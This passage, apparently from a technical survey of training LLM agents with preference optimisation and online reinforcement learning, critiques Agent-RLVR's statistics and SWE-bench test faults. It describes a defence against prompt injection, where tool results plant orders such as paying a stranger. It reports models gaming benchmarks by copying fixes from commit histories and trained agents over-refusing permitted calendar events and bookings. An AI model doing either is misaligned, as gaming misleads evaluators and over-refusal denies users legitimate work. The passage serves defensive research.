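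The repeated call becomes the rejected action. The chosen action is the first later call in the same attempt that differs from it and isn't part of a loop itself. DPO trains on both actions, conditioned on the history before the repeat. The chosen action therefore appears earlier than it happened, but the agent had learned little by then because it had only made repeated calls in between. In one attempt, the agent searched three times for an unvisited server and got the same coordinates each time, because it hadn't marked that server as visited. Marking the server is the chosen action in this pair, and the repeated search is the rejected one.

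After one epoch on 8,000 such pairs, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1% of tasks and took 4.7 steps per task, down from 15.0. Its success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, trained on pairs from their own attempts, each gained about seven points. Over 80% of the 8,000 pairs came from failed attempts, so this method can also use tasks that the agent never passed.

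Both the chosen and the rejected actions mattered. Fine-tuning on the chosen actions alone left loops in 37.7% of tasks. DPO with the same rejected actions left loops in 41.9% of tasks when the chosen action was a random one from the history, and in 36.1% when it came from another pair.

Even so, the small model mostly learned to avoid the repeat. Chen and colleagues put it back at 250 points where it had looped and recorded its next action. After training, it repeated itself 6.0% of the time, down from 15.6%, and tried to finish the task 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. The share of recorded recoveries stayed at about 20%. Stopping early prevents repeats, and it did no measurable harm here, since the model was as accurate as before on the tasks it now finished quickly. It might do harm on tasks that reward persistence.

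### A grader built from a written policy

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on what a model learns from rejected trajectories, because its DPO runs share the same chosen trajectories and differ only in the failed trajectories paired with them. The agent works on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks in which some tool results contain planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection. For example, a bill that the agent has to read might include an order to send money to a stranger. A grader that checks only the user's task could pass an agent that also obeyed the order.

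The second grader is a rule-based gate, a program that checks each tool call and denies those that the policy forbids. Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each group of tasks, and a compiler that uses a language model turned it into rules before training. Each rule specifies some tools and a condition. For example, one banking rule denies a payment if the user never named the recipient and the recipient doesn't appear in the account's history. The gate stores the user's messages separately from tool results, so text planted in a tool result can't count as the user's permission. The gate runs without a model, so it always gives the same verdict on the same trajectory, and a developer can rerun it on stored attempts.

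Let $u$ be 1 if the agent completed the user's task and 0 otherwise, and let $v$ be the number of calls the gate would deny. The combined reward is

$$r = u - \lambda v,$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty for a violation. Yu doesn't maximize this reward directly but uses its two parts to build the data:

- **The acceptance filter** keeps a trajectory if $u = 1$ and $v = 0$. Qwen3-8B produced 2,351 trajectories on the training tasks, and Yu fine-tuned it on 158 accepted ones, with at most eight per task.
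- **The preference pairs** match an accepted trajectory with a violating one on the same task. Yu cuts the violating trajectory immediately after the first turn with a denied call. This gave 113 pairs for one epoch of DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model.

The reward formula from Xiong and colleagues explains why the position of the cut matters. In a deterministic environment, the log-ratio of a complete trajectory represents its reward. If the rejected trajectory stops after step $k$, its log-ratio represents only the value of the situation it has reached, so for the optimal policy

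$$\beta\,[\Delta^*(y_w) - \Delta^*(y_{l,\le k})] = r(y_w) - V(s_{k+1}).$$

When the rejected trajectory is cut short, the preference label is right if the chosen trajectory's reward is higher than anything the agent could still have earned after the cut. A cut after a denied call meets this condition because the penalty is already certain. Before the call, the agent could still have finished the task without a violation, so a cut there can penalize good steps.

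### What the controls isolate

Yu compared five sources of rejected examples, each time starting DPO from the same fine-tuned model. The scores are for user tasks absent from training, with attacks present and the gate switched off:

| Training | Violating trajectories (%) | Successful attacks (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 28.8 | 5.5 | 40.2 |
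| DPO, failures without violations | 31.9 | 6.5 | 41.0 |
| DPO, any failures | 20.2 | 1.2 | 45.1 |
| DPO, attack-labelled trajectories | 22.0 | 0.4 | 40.2 |
| DPO, gate-labelled, cut at random | 16.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 |
| DPO, gate-labelled, cut at the denied call | 10.3 | 0.5 | 39.9 |

The attack-labelled and random-cut rows come from single runs, while the other trained rows average three.

Filtering out trajectories that failed the gate did little by itself to reduce violations. Fine-tuning on all 570 successful training trajectories already lowered the violation rate to 30.8%, because only 71 of them contained a violation.

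DPO on failures without violations did not make the agent more compliant. These pairs had the same good examples on the chosen side and real failures on the rejected side, but they didn't contrast permitted calls with forbidden ones. When Yu drew failures without consulting the gate, 55% contained a violation, and the violation rate fell to 20.2%. The attack labels, which marked trajectories where the attacker's goal succeeded, gave a similar rate of 22.0%, and 54% of those trajectories contained a violation. The violation-free control had fewer pairs, 73 compared with 113, but a run on 73 gate-labelled pairs reached 6.2%, so the number of pairs doesn't explain the gap.

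The gate supplied both the training labels and the main measure of success, so that measure favors the gate-labelled pairs. The attack-labelled pairs did just as well when measured by successful attacks, which is a more independent measure.

The choice of failures clearly mattered. The exact position of the cut probably did too, though this is less certain. With the same random seed, moving the cut from the denied call to a random turn raised violations from 9.2% to 16.9%. On the 230 test cases that every model could finish within its context limit, the difference was 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0 to 17.3. Yu also built 41 situations in which the agent could call a tool with either a permitted or a forbidden target. Neither model made the forbidden call. The model trained with the cut at the denied call made the permitted call in 10 situations and the other model did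 in 7, so cutting at the denied call may suppress fewer legitimate actions.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, and that making the rejected ones worse helps little once the contrast is clear. Yu's results are compatible with this, since the rejected examples had to contain the behavior Yu wanted to remove but didn't have to be worse in any other way.

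### Transfer to new rules, and lost travel tasks

To test transfer, Yu trained an agent only on banking and travel tasks, then tested it on office tasks, which have their own rule set. Violations fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, close to the 14.1% of an agent trained on all three. Most of the improvement was on the email-sending and calendar-event creation tools, which the office tasks share with travel. Violations involving file deletion, which only the office tasks include, rose from 3.9% to 8.3%. The two rule sets also share some conditions, and the policies took the benchmark's attacks into account, so an unrelated policy would be a harder test.

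Completion on travel tasks fell from 33.3% to 16.7%, a serious drop that the overall completion rate doesn't show. On the two travel test tasks that require the agent to change something, completion fell from 64.3% to zero. Both require creating a calendar event, and the trained agent stopped creating any. In banking, permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 trajectories. The agent had partly learned to avoid the guarded tools instead of checking whether a call was allowed.

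Part of the cause is imbalance, because avoiding a tool lowers the loss if the tool appears mostly in rejected examples. Having some good examples wasn't enough to prevent this, since the training attempts included 25 legitimate calendar events. Yu rebuilt the pairs so that each tool's rejected uses were at most twice its legitimate ones. Overall completion rose to 43.9%, with violations in 11.0% of trajectories, but travel completion stayed at 16.7%.

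The same problem was worse on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. After DPO, the agent did not change any bookings in 60 conversations, so its violation rate was zero, but its success rate fell from 40.0% to 31.7%. Most of the rejected trajectories contained the kinds of change that the tasks required.

The gate also made mistakes of its own. One rule allowed a calendar event only if the user had requested some change, which it detected from a list of twelve words such as "schedule" and "update". A user who asked the agent to "add an event" therefore got a refusal. Of the 71 successful trajectories with a violation, 26 were cases in which the gate denied exactly what the user had requested. Yu found these by replaying the untrained model's successful attempts through the gate, a check that costs almost nothing and belongs before training. (Yu reports the errors but trained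 with the rules unchanged.)

### Checking for accidental differences

A model trained on a pair learns whatever differs between the two trajectories. In Yu's data, the difference was sometimes the violation and sometimes only the use of a tool. It can also be length, style or which model wrote the text.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied the last of these in ordinary chat, coding and maths answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) had proposed a cheap way to build pairs, in which a larger model writes every chosen answer and a smaller one every rejected answer. Suppose some irrelevant feature, such as a closing summary, appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen answers and $p_r$ of the rejected ones. Someone who looked only at that feature could pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

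$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

Suppose the chosen answers come from a larger model that adds a summary 90% of the time, and the rejected ones from a smaller model that adds one 30% of the time. Picking the answer with a summary, and guessing when both or neither have one, then finds the chosen answer 80% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't lower this figure. In the pairs that Curci and colleagues generated, the chosen answer was the longer one 82% of the time for one pair of Qwen models and 87% for a pair of Gemma models. A pair of OLMo models produced answers of almost equal length, but a simple classifier could still tell their maths answers apart fairly well by formatting alone, and it separated another pair of models perfectly.

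Training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on such pairs lowered its average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while training on pairs from many models ranked by a judge raised it by 4.8. The judge accounts for some of that gap. When the researchers drew answers from nine models without a judge, three of the four models they trained improved more than with a single pair of models, but the gains were well below those from the judged data.

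*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) found that plain DPO lowered the factual accuracy of all three models tested. The drop was largest where most of the rejected answers were actually correct. In those pairs, the chosen and rejected answers differed almost only in style. Software tests that reject correct fixes produce the same kind of pair.

A developer can look for accidental differences before training:

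1. Compare the two sides on length, number of steps, formatting, use of each tool, and whether the attempt ended with a submission.
2. Count which model, scaffold and prompt produced each side. If a teacher wrote all the chosen trajectories, add some of the teacher's failures to the rejected side and some of the agent's passes to the chosen side.
3. Train a small classifier to pick the chosen side from these features alone, and test it on pairs from other tasks. Accuracy near 50% is reassuring. If it's much higher, find out which features are responsible, because some of them, such as running the tests before submitting, may be worth learning.
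4. Look for necessary tools that appear mostly on the rejected side, and add passing attempts that use them or remove some of the failures.
5. If the pairs target a particular fault, train a second model with the same chosen examples and rejected ones that lack the fault. If it improves just as much, the gain came from something else.

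## Agent-RLVR: a complete run and what its numbers show

Agent-RLVR (Da et al., June 2025) uses every stage described so far: test graders, repeated sampling, guided retries, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. After training, an open model fixed 22.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, up from 9.4%. That gain is far too large to be chance, but it is much less clear how much of it came from guidance or DPO.

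### From 817 tasks to 4,093 pairs

The training set has 817 Python tasks from 27 projects, none of them used in SWE-bench. Da and colleagues took 593 tasks from SWE-Gym and collected 219 themselves. Those add up to 812, and the paper doesn't account for the other five.

Agent-RLVR sampled 16 attempts per task, or at least 13,072 trajectories, but the final dataset has only 8,186. Exactly half of these, 4,093, passed. Only about a sixth of unguided attempts passed, so the even split must come from the pairing step, which matched each passing trajectory with an unguided failure on the same task. The dataset is therefore best understood as 4,093 preference pairs. That averages five per task, but tasks without a pass contribute none, and the paper mentions no cap on how many pairs each of the others can contribute.

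Training had two stages:

| Stage | Data | Epochs | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20% of the passing trajectories (about 819), all unguided | 5 | 0.00001 |
| DPO | All 4,093 pairs | 1 | 0.000001 |

Another passage puts the first stage at 20% of the whole dataset, which would be about 1,637 trajectories. The paper gives no value for $\beta$, so nobody can repeat the DPO stage exactly.

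The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, trained for 10 hours on 32 Nvidia H100 processors, or 320 GPU-hours. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models needed 64 and 96 GPU-hours. These figures exclude the compute used to sample the attempts and run the tests.

Da and colleagues also used the data to train a separate 32-billion-parameter reward model that scores a patch for a given issue. The agent can then write 32 patches for each test task and submit the highest-scoring one.

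### The scores

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. Six of them wouldn't build, but Da and colleagues kept them in the total. For single attempts they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. The next part explains how the last column below is calculated.

| Model and training | Solved (%) | Reported "STD" | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder-14B, untrained | 6.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
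| Coder-14B, full method | 18.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Coder-32B, untrained | 8.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Coder-32B, full method | 21.6 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 72B, untrained | 9.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 72B, supervised fine-tuning only | 20.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 72B, without guidance | 19.8 | – | 3.5 |
| 72B, full method | 22.4 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 72B, full method, best of 32 by reward model | 27.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

With 32 attempts per task, the 72B model solved 38.4% of tasks at least once when trained with guidance and 34.2% when trained without it. A perfect selector would have scored 38.4% with the guided model, 16 points more than a single attempt. Selecting with the reward model gained 5.4 of those points.

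Supervised fine-tuning alone raised the score by 11.4 points. The full method scored only 1.6 points higher than fine-tuning alone and 2.6 points higher than the version without guidance, and the case for DPO and guidance depends on these two small differences.

### What the "STD" column measures

The results table labels its error figures "STD", short for standard deviation, but they appear to be something else. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a pass rate $p$ measured on $n$ tasks as

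$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and the 95% confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 22.4% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.86 points and the half-width of the interval is 3.7. After rounding, all eight reported figures are within 0.1 point of this half-width. A reader who took them for standard errors would think the scores were about half as precise as they are.

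The intervals account for chance in which 500 tasks are in the benchmark and in how one attempt at each turned out, but not for variation between training runs. They are also slightly too narrow, because all 500 tasks come from 12 projects, and Miller shows that related questions carry less information than independent ones.

### Which gaps are larger than the noise

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$. When both models attempt the same tasks, a paired comparison is usually more precise because it cancels some of the variation in difficulty. It requires both models' results on every task, which the paper doesn't include. But *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on SWE-bench Verified and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as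 that of a single score. The last column below applies this rule using the higher score in each comparison.

| Comparison (72B model) | Gap in points | Gap in tasks | 95% interval, unpaired | 95% interval, paired (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method vs untrained | 13.0 | 65 | 8.5 to 17.5 | 9.3 to 16.7 |
| Full method vs fine-tuning only | 1.6 | 8 | −3.5 to 6.7 | −2.1 to 5.3 |
| Full method vs no guidance | 2.6 | 13 | −2.5 to 7.7 | −1.1 to 6.3 |
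| The same, pass@32 | 4.2 | 21 | −1.8 to 10.2 | −0.1 to 8.5 |
| Best of 32 vs single attempt | 5.4 | 27 | 0.0 to 10.8 | 1.5 to 9.3 |

The gain over the untrained model is clear under either method, and the two smaller models gained almost as much (11.2 and 12.8 points). The gaps of 1.6 and 2.6 points are both within the noise.

Could the true paired intervals be narrow enough to change this? Suppose the full method solves $b$ tasks that the fine-tuned model misses, and misses $c$ tasks that the fine-tuned model solves. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level if

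$$\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} > 1.96.$$

Here $b - c = 8$, so the two models would have to disagree on no more than 16 of the 500 tasks. Wang's rule predicts about 87 disagreements. Even a single model can get different results on more than 16 tasks when it is run in two different scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, which solves about 96% of the benchmark's 642 tasks, solved 36 of them in only one of two scaffolds.

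Scores also vary between identical runs of the same agent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified and found that each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five.

Greedy decoding doesn't remove this variation, because small numerical differences on the server can change an early token and, with it, the rest of the attempt. Greedy decoding can also change the score. DeepSWE-preview, a coding model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature zero. The gaps between the *Agent-RLVR* models might therefore differ at the temperature people would use in practice.

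Scores also vary between training runs, and the paper appears to report only one run for each row. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their training on the original SWE-Gym tasks with three random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.1 points. If the *Agent-RLVR* runs varied as much, two runs of the same method would typically differ by two or three points.

Guidance may still help, since the paired estimate allows a benefit of up to six points. The best evidence for it is the pass@32 gap, which is close to significant, and the rule probably overstates the noise when each task gets 32 attempts. With more attempts, the gap between the two models grows in percentage points but not in relative terms. The model trained with guidance solved 13% more tasks than the other with one attempt and 12% more with 32. Da and colleagues suggest that the gap widens because guidance makes the agent's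 attempts more diverse, but the guided model could simply be slightly better overall.

### What else differed between the models

Even if the gaps were real, the comparisons don't isolate the effect of guidance or of DPO. For the version without guidance, Da and colleagues left the guided pairs out of the DPO stage without replacing them, so that model trained on fewer pairs and probably on fewer distinct tasks. Any extra pairs, including ones from more unguided sampling, might have helped as much as the guided ones.

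The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also hard to interpret, because the fine-tuned baseline may not be the model from which DPO started. Agent-RLVR describes the baseline separately from the short fine-tuning stage before DPO, and reports tuning the baseline's learning rate and number of epochs by grid search. If the two models are different, the paper never reports the score of DPO's starting model, and the 1.6-point difference doesn't measure what DPO added.

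The 13-point gain is also confounded, because some of the training trajectories came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger model, and the paper doesn't report how many. The experiments with failed SWE-smith trajectories showed that a weak model can improve greatly by imitating a stronger one, even when the stronger one's attempts fail. The result is good evidence that this mixture of data trains a better agent, but not that a 72-billion-parameter model can improve this much by training only on its own trajectories.

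The scaffold limits how far the result generalizes to other agents. Da and colleagues used a two-stage version of Agentless that omits the original's step of generating and running tests to choose a patch, so the agent gets no feedback on whether its patch works. Its fine-tuning examples also had to fit into 8,000 tokens. An agent that runs dozens of commands has more ways to fail and more chances to recover, so DPO might help it more or less than it did here. Part of the gain may also come from the model learning to give answers in the form the scaffold requires.

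The experiment also covers only one round, with no online training. Da and colleagues expect that an online algorithm would have produced a larger gain, but they didn't test one because it needs extra infrastructure. In a description of the work for Scale AI, which carried it out, Siegel and Hendryx say only the student was trained while the teacher stayed fixed. They expect later versions to repeat the process or train both models together.

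### SWE-bench Verified in late 2026

The scores were modest even at the time. The comparison table in the *Agent-RLVR* paper lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 50.8% with the full Agentless scaffold. By September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests models, with a score of 97.0%. Qwen 3.8 27B, with well under half the parameters of the 72B model, scored 86.0%. A score of 22.4% would rank second to last among the 88 entries, though the scaffolds differ. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new releases because the leading scores are so close to the maximum.

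Audits have also found serious faults in the tasks. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. They found material faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks:

- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** require a particular implementation. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
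- **Wide tests (18.8%)** check behavior that the issue doesn't describe. One pull request fixed three bugs, and its tests cover all three, but the agent receives the report of only one.
- **Other faults** account for the remaining 5.1%.

These faults make the highest scores suspicious. A model that scores 97.0% fails 15 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Better guesses about a project's conventions could explain some of these passes, and memory probably explains others. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. In one of these tasks, the hidden tests required a parameter that the issue didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

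Memorization matters less for *Agent-RLVR*, because the trained and untrained versions started from the same weights. It could still affect the result if fine-tuning helped the model use what it remembered. Tests that accept wrong patches are a bigger concern. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks, and the new tests rejected 19.8% of the previously passing patches from 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place. If the same share of the 72B model's 112 passing patches were wrong, that would be about 22 tasks, far more than the 8 that separate it from the fine-tuned baseline.

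### SWE-Bench Pro and its repair

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It has 731 public tasks in several programming languages, with longer changes and human-written requirements. Five months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that 200 of the tasks were judged broken in a review led by AI agents, and 249 in a separate review by engineers. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models passed tasks by copying fixes from the projects' commit histories.

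Dan and colleagues then repaired it. Jeff Da, the first author of *Agent-RLVR*, is also a joint first author of the repair work. They edited 391 tasks and removed 89, which left 642. When the hidden tests required something missing from the instructions, the team added it to the instructions and left the tests unchanged. When the tests were faulty, they usually removed the task. To check repaired instructions, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or the reference fix solved the task from the new text.

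They also blocked the agents' internet access. Before that, one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

The strongest system now solves 99.4% of the repaired tasks, so the benchmark can't rank the best models. It's still useful for the smaller models that most training experiments use, such as Qwen3.5-9B, the base model in the SWE-Gym audit, which started at 53.8%. The 51 hardest tasks form a separate set on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. That set is too small to measure modest training gains, because the 95% interval around a score of 52.9% is about ±14 points.

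### A replication that could settle the question

To find out what each part of the method contributes, a replication would train at least four versions of the same model on the same tasks:

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning data | DPO pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's own unguided passes | None |
| B | Same as A | Unguided only |
| C | Same as A | Same number as B, some with guided passes |
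| D | Same number as A, some from a stronger model | Same as C |

Comparing A with B would measure the effect of DPO, comparing B with C the effect of guidance, and comparing C with D the effect of the stronger model's trajectories. Version A should also get a longer fine-tuning run, so that extra training alone can't explain an advantage for B.

Keeping the number of pairs equal tests whether the model learns more from guided pairs than from unguided ones, but not whether guidance justifies the extra attempts and the teacher it requires. Testing that would take a second version of B that uses the same budget for more unguided sampling. All versions should use audited tasks, since 593 of the original 817 came from SWE-Gym, where more than half the tasks that Zhang and colleagues judged had tests that reject some correct fixes.

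Each version also needs several training runs. If the standard deviation between runs is $s$, the number of runs per version needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ is roughly

$$n = \frac{2s^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With $s = 2.1$, the figure from the SWE-Gym experiment, detecting a 2.6-point difference takes about 10 runs each, and a 1.6-point difference takes about 27. Ten runs each of B and C would take 6,400 GPU-hours with the 72B model but only 1,280 with the 14B model, so it makes sense to start with the smaller model. Repeated evaluations of each trained model would help, but they can't replace repeated training. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between evaluations, detecting a two-point difference even between two fixed agents takes nine runs of each.

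More runs on the same 500 tasks don't show whether a gain carries over to other tasks, so a second benchmark is necessary. The repaired SWE-Bench Pro is a reasonable choice because it covers other projects and languages. The SWE-Gym experiment, which used matched training sets, three seeds and two benchmarks, is a good design to follow. Zhang and colleagues also used a separate set of 100 tasks to choose when to stop training. Anyone replicating the run should also publish the result of every attempt, so that others can make paired comparisons and regrade the patches if the tests improve.

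Scores for a single attempt and for the best of several belong in separate columns, with the number of attempts and the selection method stated. The *Agent-RLVR* comparison table lists both kinds in one column, so its 72B model, which scored 27.8% with 32 attempts, appears seven points ahead of the 32B agent that Pan and colleagues trained on SWE-Gym, which scored 20.6% with one. When Pan and colleagues used a trained model to choose among several attempts, their agent scored 32.0%, four points higher than the *Agent-RLVR* result.

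## Offline preference training compared and combined with online reinforcement learning

*Agent-RLVR* used no online training, so evidence comparing the two methods has to come from other work. Researchers have measured how much worse models perform on single replies when trained offline instead of online. There is much less evidence for multi-step agents, and most of it compares systems that differ in several ways at once.

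### How GRPO scores a group of attempts

Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times and passes twice. The mean reward $\mu$ is 0.25 and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.433. GRPO gives an attempt with reward $r_i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

which is $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$ for each pass and $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$ for each failure. The update makes every token the agent wrote in a passing attempt more likely, and every token it wrote in a failing one less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Tool results stay masked, as in DPO.

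If all eight attempts pass, the mean is 1, so every $r_i - \mu$ is 0 and the group provides no training signal. The same happens if all eight fail, and in both cases the developer still pays for eight containers. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes how DAPO, a variant of GRPO, keeps sampling until the batch contains only groups with both passes and failures. This gets expensive when most tasks are too easy or too hard.

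Many developers leave out the division by $\sigma$. When one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is 0.875 without the division and 2.65 with it, so dividing shifts weight towards the hardest and easiest tasks.

Attempts also go stale when several updates use the same batch. GRPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho$ between a token's current probability and its probability at sampling time, and maximizes

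$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in a passing attempt stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 20% more likely, whereas the DPO loss has no such cutoff.

Given the same attempts, GRPO and DPO initially update the policy in the same direction. If $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability over the passing and failing attempts, then the GRPO update without the division by $\sigma$ is $Gp(1-p)(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-)$ for $G$ attempts, of which a share $p$ pass. In this example, that is $1.5\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-)$. The same eight attempts make 12 preference pairs, and while the policy still equals the reference model, a DPO step averaged over those pairs is $\frac{\beta}{2}(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-)$. The updates differ afterwards because offline DPO keeps using the stored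 attempts, while online GRPO samples new ones.

Like DPO, GRPO doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a long trajectory. In a failed attempt, opening the right file gets the same advantage of −0.58 as making the wrong edit. *Group Verification-based Policy Optimization for Interactive Coding Agents* adjusts the advantage at individual steps, using signals such as syntax errors and crashes. In AppWorld, its 32-billion-parameter agent beat the best earlier agent of that size trained with reinforcement learning by 3.7%.

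### Containers, waiting time and stale data

| | Offline | Repeated rounds | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | Any number, whenever machines are free | A burst before each round | Hundreds at once, throughout training |
| Waiting | None during training | Between rounds | At every update, unless sampling and training overlap |
| Age of the data | Grows throughout training | Up to one round | Zero to a few updates |

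Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) shows what the last column involves for a coding agent. (The agent shares its name with the benchmark on which Mehta and colleagues tested their model.) Each update needed eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, so 512 containers ran in parallel. When several experiments ran at once, thousands of containers crashed the software that managed them, and the team had to spread them over a cluster of machines with about 200 processor cores each. The run took six days on 64 H100s, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. The 72B model in *Agent-RLVR* took 320 GPU-hours to train, excluding sampling.

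To save time, the team also gave each patch only five minutes to pass its tests, while the official benchmark allows thirty. A correct patch with a slow test suite therefore scored 0 in training. In offline training, the developer has time to let the tests finish.

Waiting slows online training even without containers. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of fully open models, describes online training on single-reply tasks in maths, code and chat. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 20 machines generated answers and 8 did the training, but the training machines were idle 75% of the time. Agents also have to wait for their tools. *OffSeeker* reports that a trial of GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter research agent took 20 to 30 minutes per update and cost about $350 in search fees for 50 updates.

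Developers reduce the waiting by training on answers from slightly older versions of the model. *Olmo 3* sends new weights to the sampling machines mid-answer, so several versions of the model may write one answer. This raised throughput up to fourfold without hurting accuracy. In *Limite 1B*, a report on a small maths model, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) made 7 to 19 updates for each version of the model that generated answers. Much of what developers call online training is therefore semi-online on Lanchantin and colleagues' scale.

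Overlapping generation and training can also skew the data. If the trainer takes each group as soon as it finishes, short attempts and easy problems reach it first. To avoid this, Prignano and colleagues accept some delay and wait for a whole batch of groups to finish before using any of them.

Failures also disrupt online training more than offline training. In *SPOGW*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write workflows, programs that chain several language-model calls together. Scoring a workflow means running it, and they found that one hung program or failed call could halt the entire training run. When attempts are collected before training, the developer just discards the affected one.

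### Offline, semi-online and online training on the same problems

The cleanest comparison is by Lanchantin and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the sampling model. The first three columns show accuracy on maths problems after training with an answer checker. The last column shows the win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, with GPT-4o as judge, after separate training with a reward model.

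| Training method | Math500 (%) | NuminaMath (%) | AMC23 (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 |
| DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 |
| DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | – | 58.5 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 |

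Offline DPO got a little over half of the available gain on Math500 and about a quarter of it on AlpacaEval. On maths, the methods with fresher data scored too close together for their order to mean much, and refreshing the data every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it at every update.

The maths result is confounded because the offline run kept its original reference model, while the semi-online and online DPO runs replaced theirs at each refresh. Xiong and colleagues found that replacing the reference helps by itself. But in the chat experiment, every DPO run kept the original reference and the gap between the offline run and the others was larger, so stale data is probably the main cause.

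The choice of loss made little difference. For DPO, Lanchantin and colleagues normally picked one correct and one incorrect answer at random. Using every possible pair made no substantial difference, and neither did adding the GRPO loss. For GRPO, going from four answers per problem to eight raised Math500 from 55.7% to 58.1%, and twelve gave 57.6%. The similar results for the two losses are less surprising because DPO and GRPO have the same gradient direction when the policy equals the reference model. In the online maths run, the reference model was always the current policy, so each DPO update started from that point.

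However, online DPO was less stable. With a fixed reference model on maths, answers could collapse to a few words, because short answers were more often correct at the start of training and the model overlearned the pattern. Replacing the reference at each refresh prevented the collapse. On chat, $s = 100$ was too unstable, perhaps because the 1,000 training prompts ran out after about 32 updates. The model's next-token predictions also became much less varied in all the semi-online and online maths runs, and a penalty meant to prevent this didn't work reliably.

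This evidence all comes from single replies by one 8-billion-parameter model, and no equally controlled comparison for agents seems to exist yet. Stale data could well hurt an agent more, because once training changes an early step, the agent ends up in situations that its stored trajectories never reached.

### Offline agents against online ones

*OffSeeker* makes the best case for training agents offline. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 research trajectories from stronger models and then trained it with DPO on 21,000 preference pairs. For these pairs, the fine-tuned model made several attempts at each question, and a judge model scored them for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. Pairing each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst gave up to four pairs per question. No program checked the attempts, so the pairs have all the problems of using a model as the grader.

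WebExplorer-8B, which had online training, is the closest rival of the same size:

| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | HLE | XBench | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
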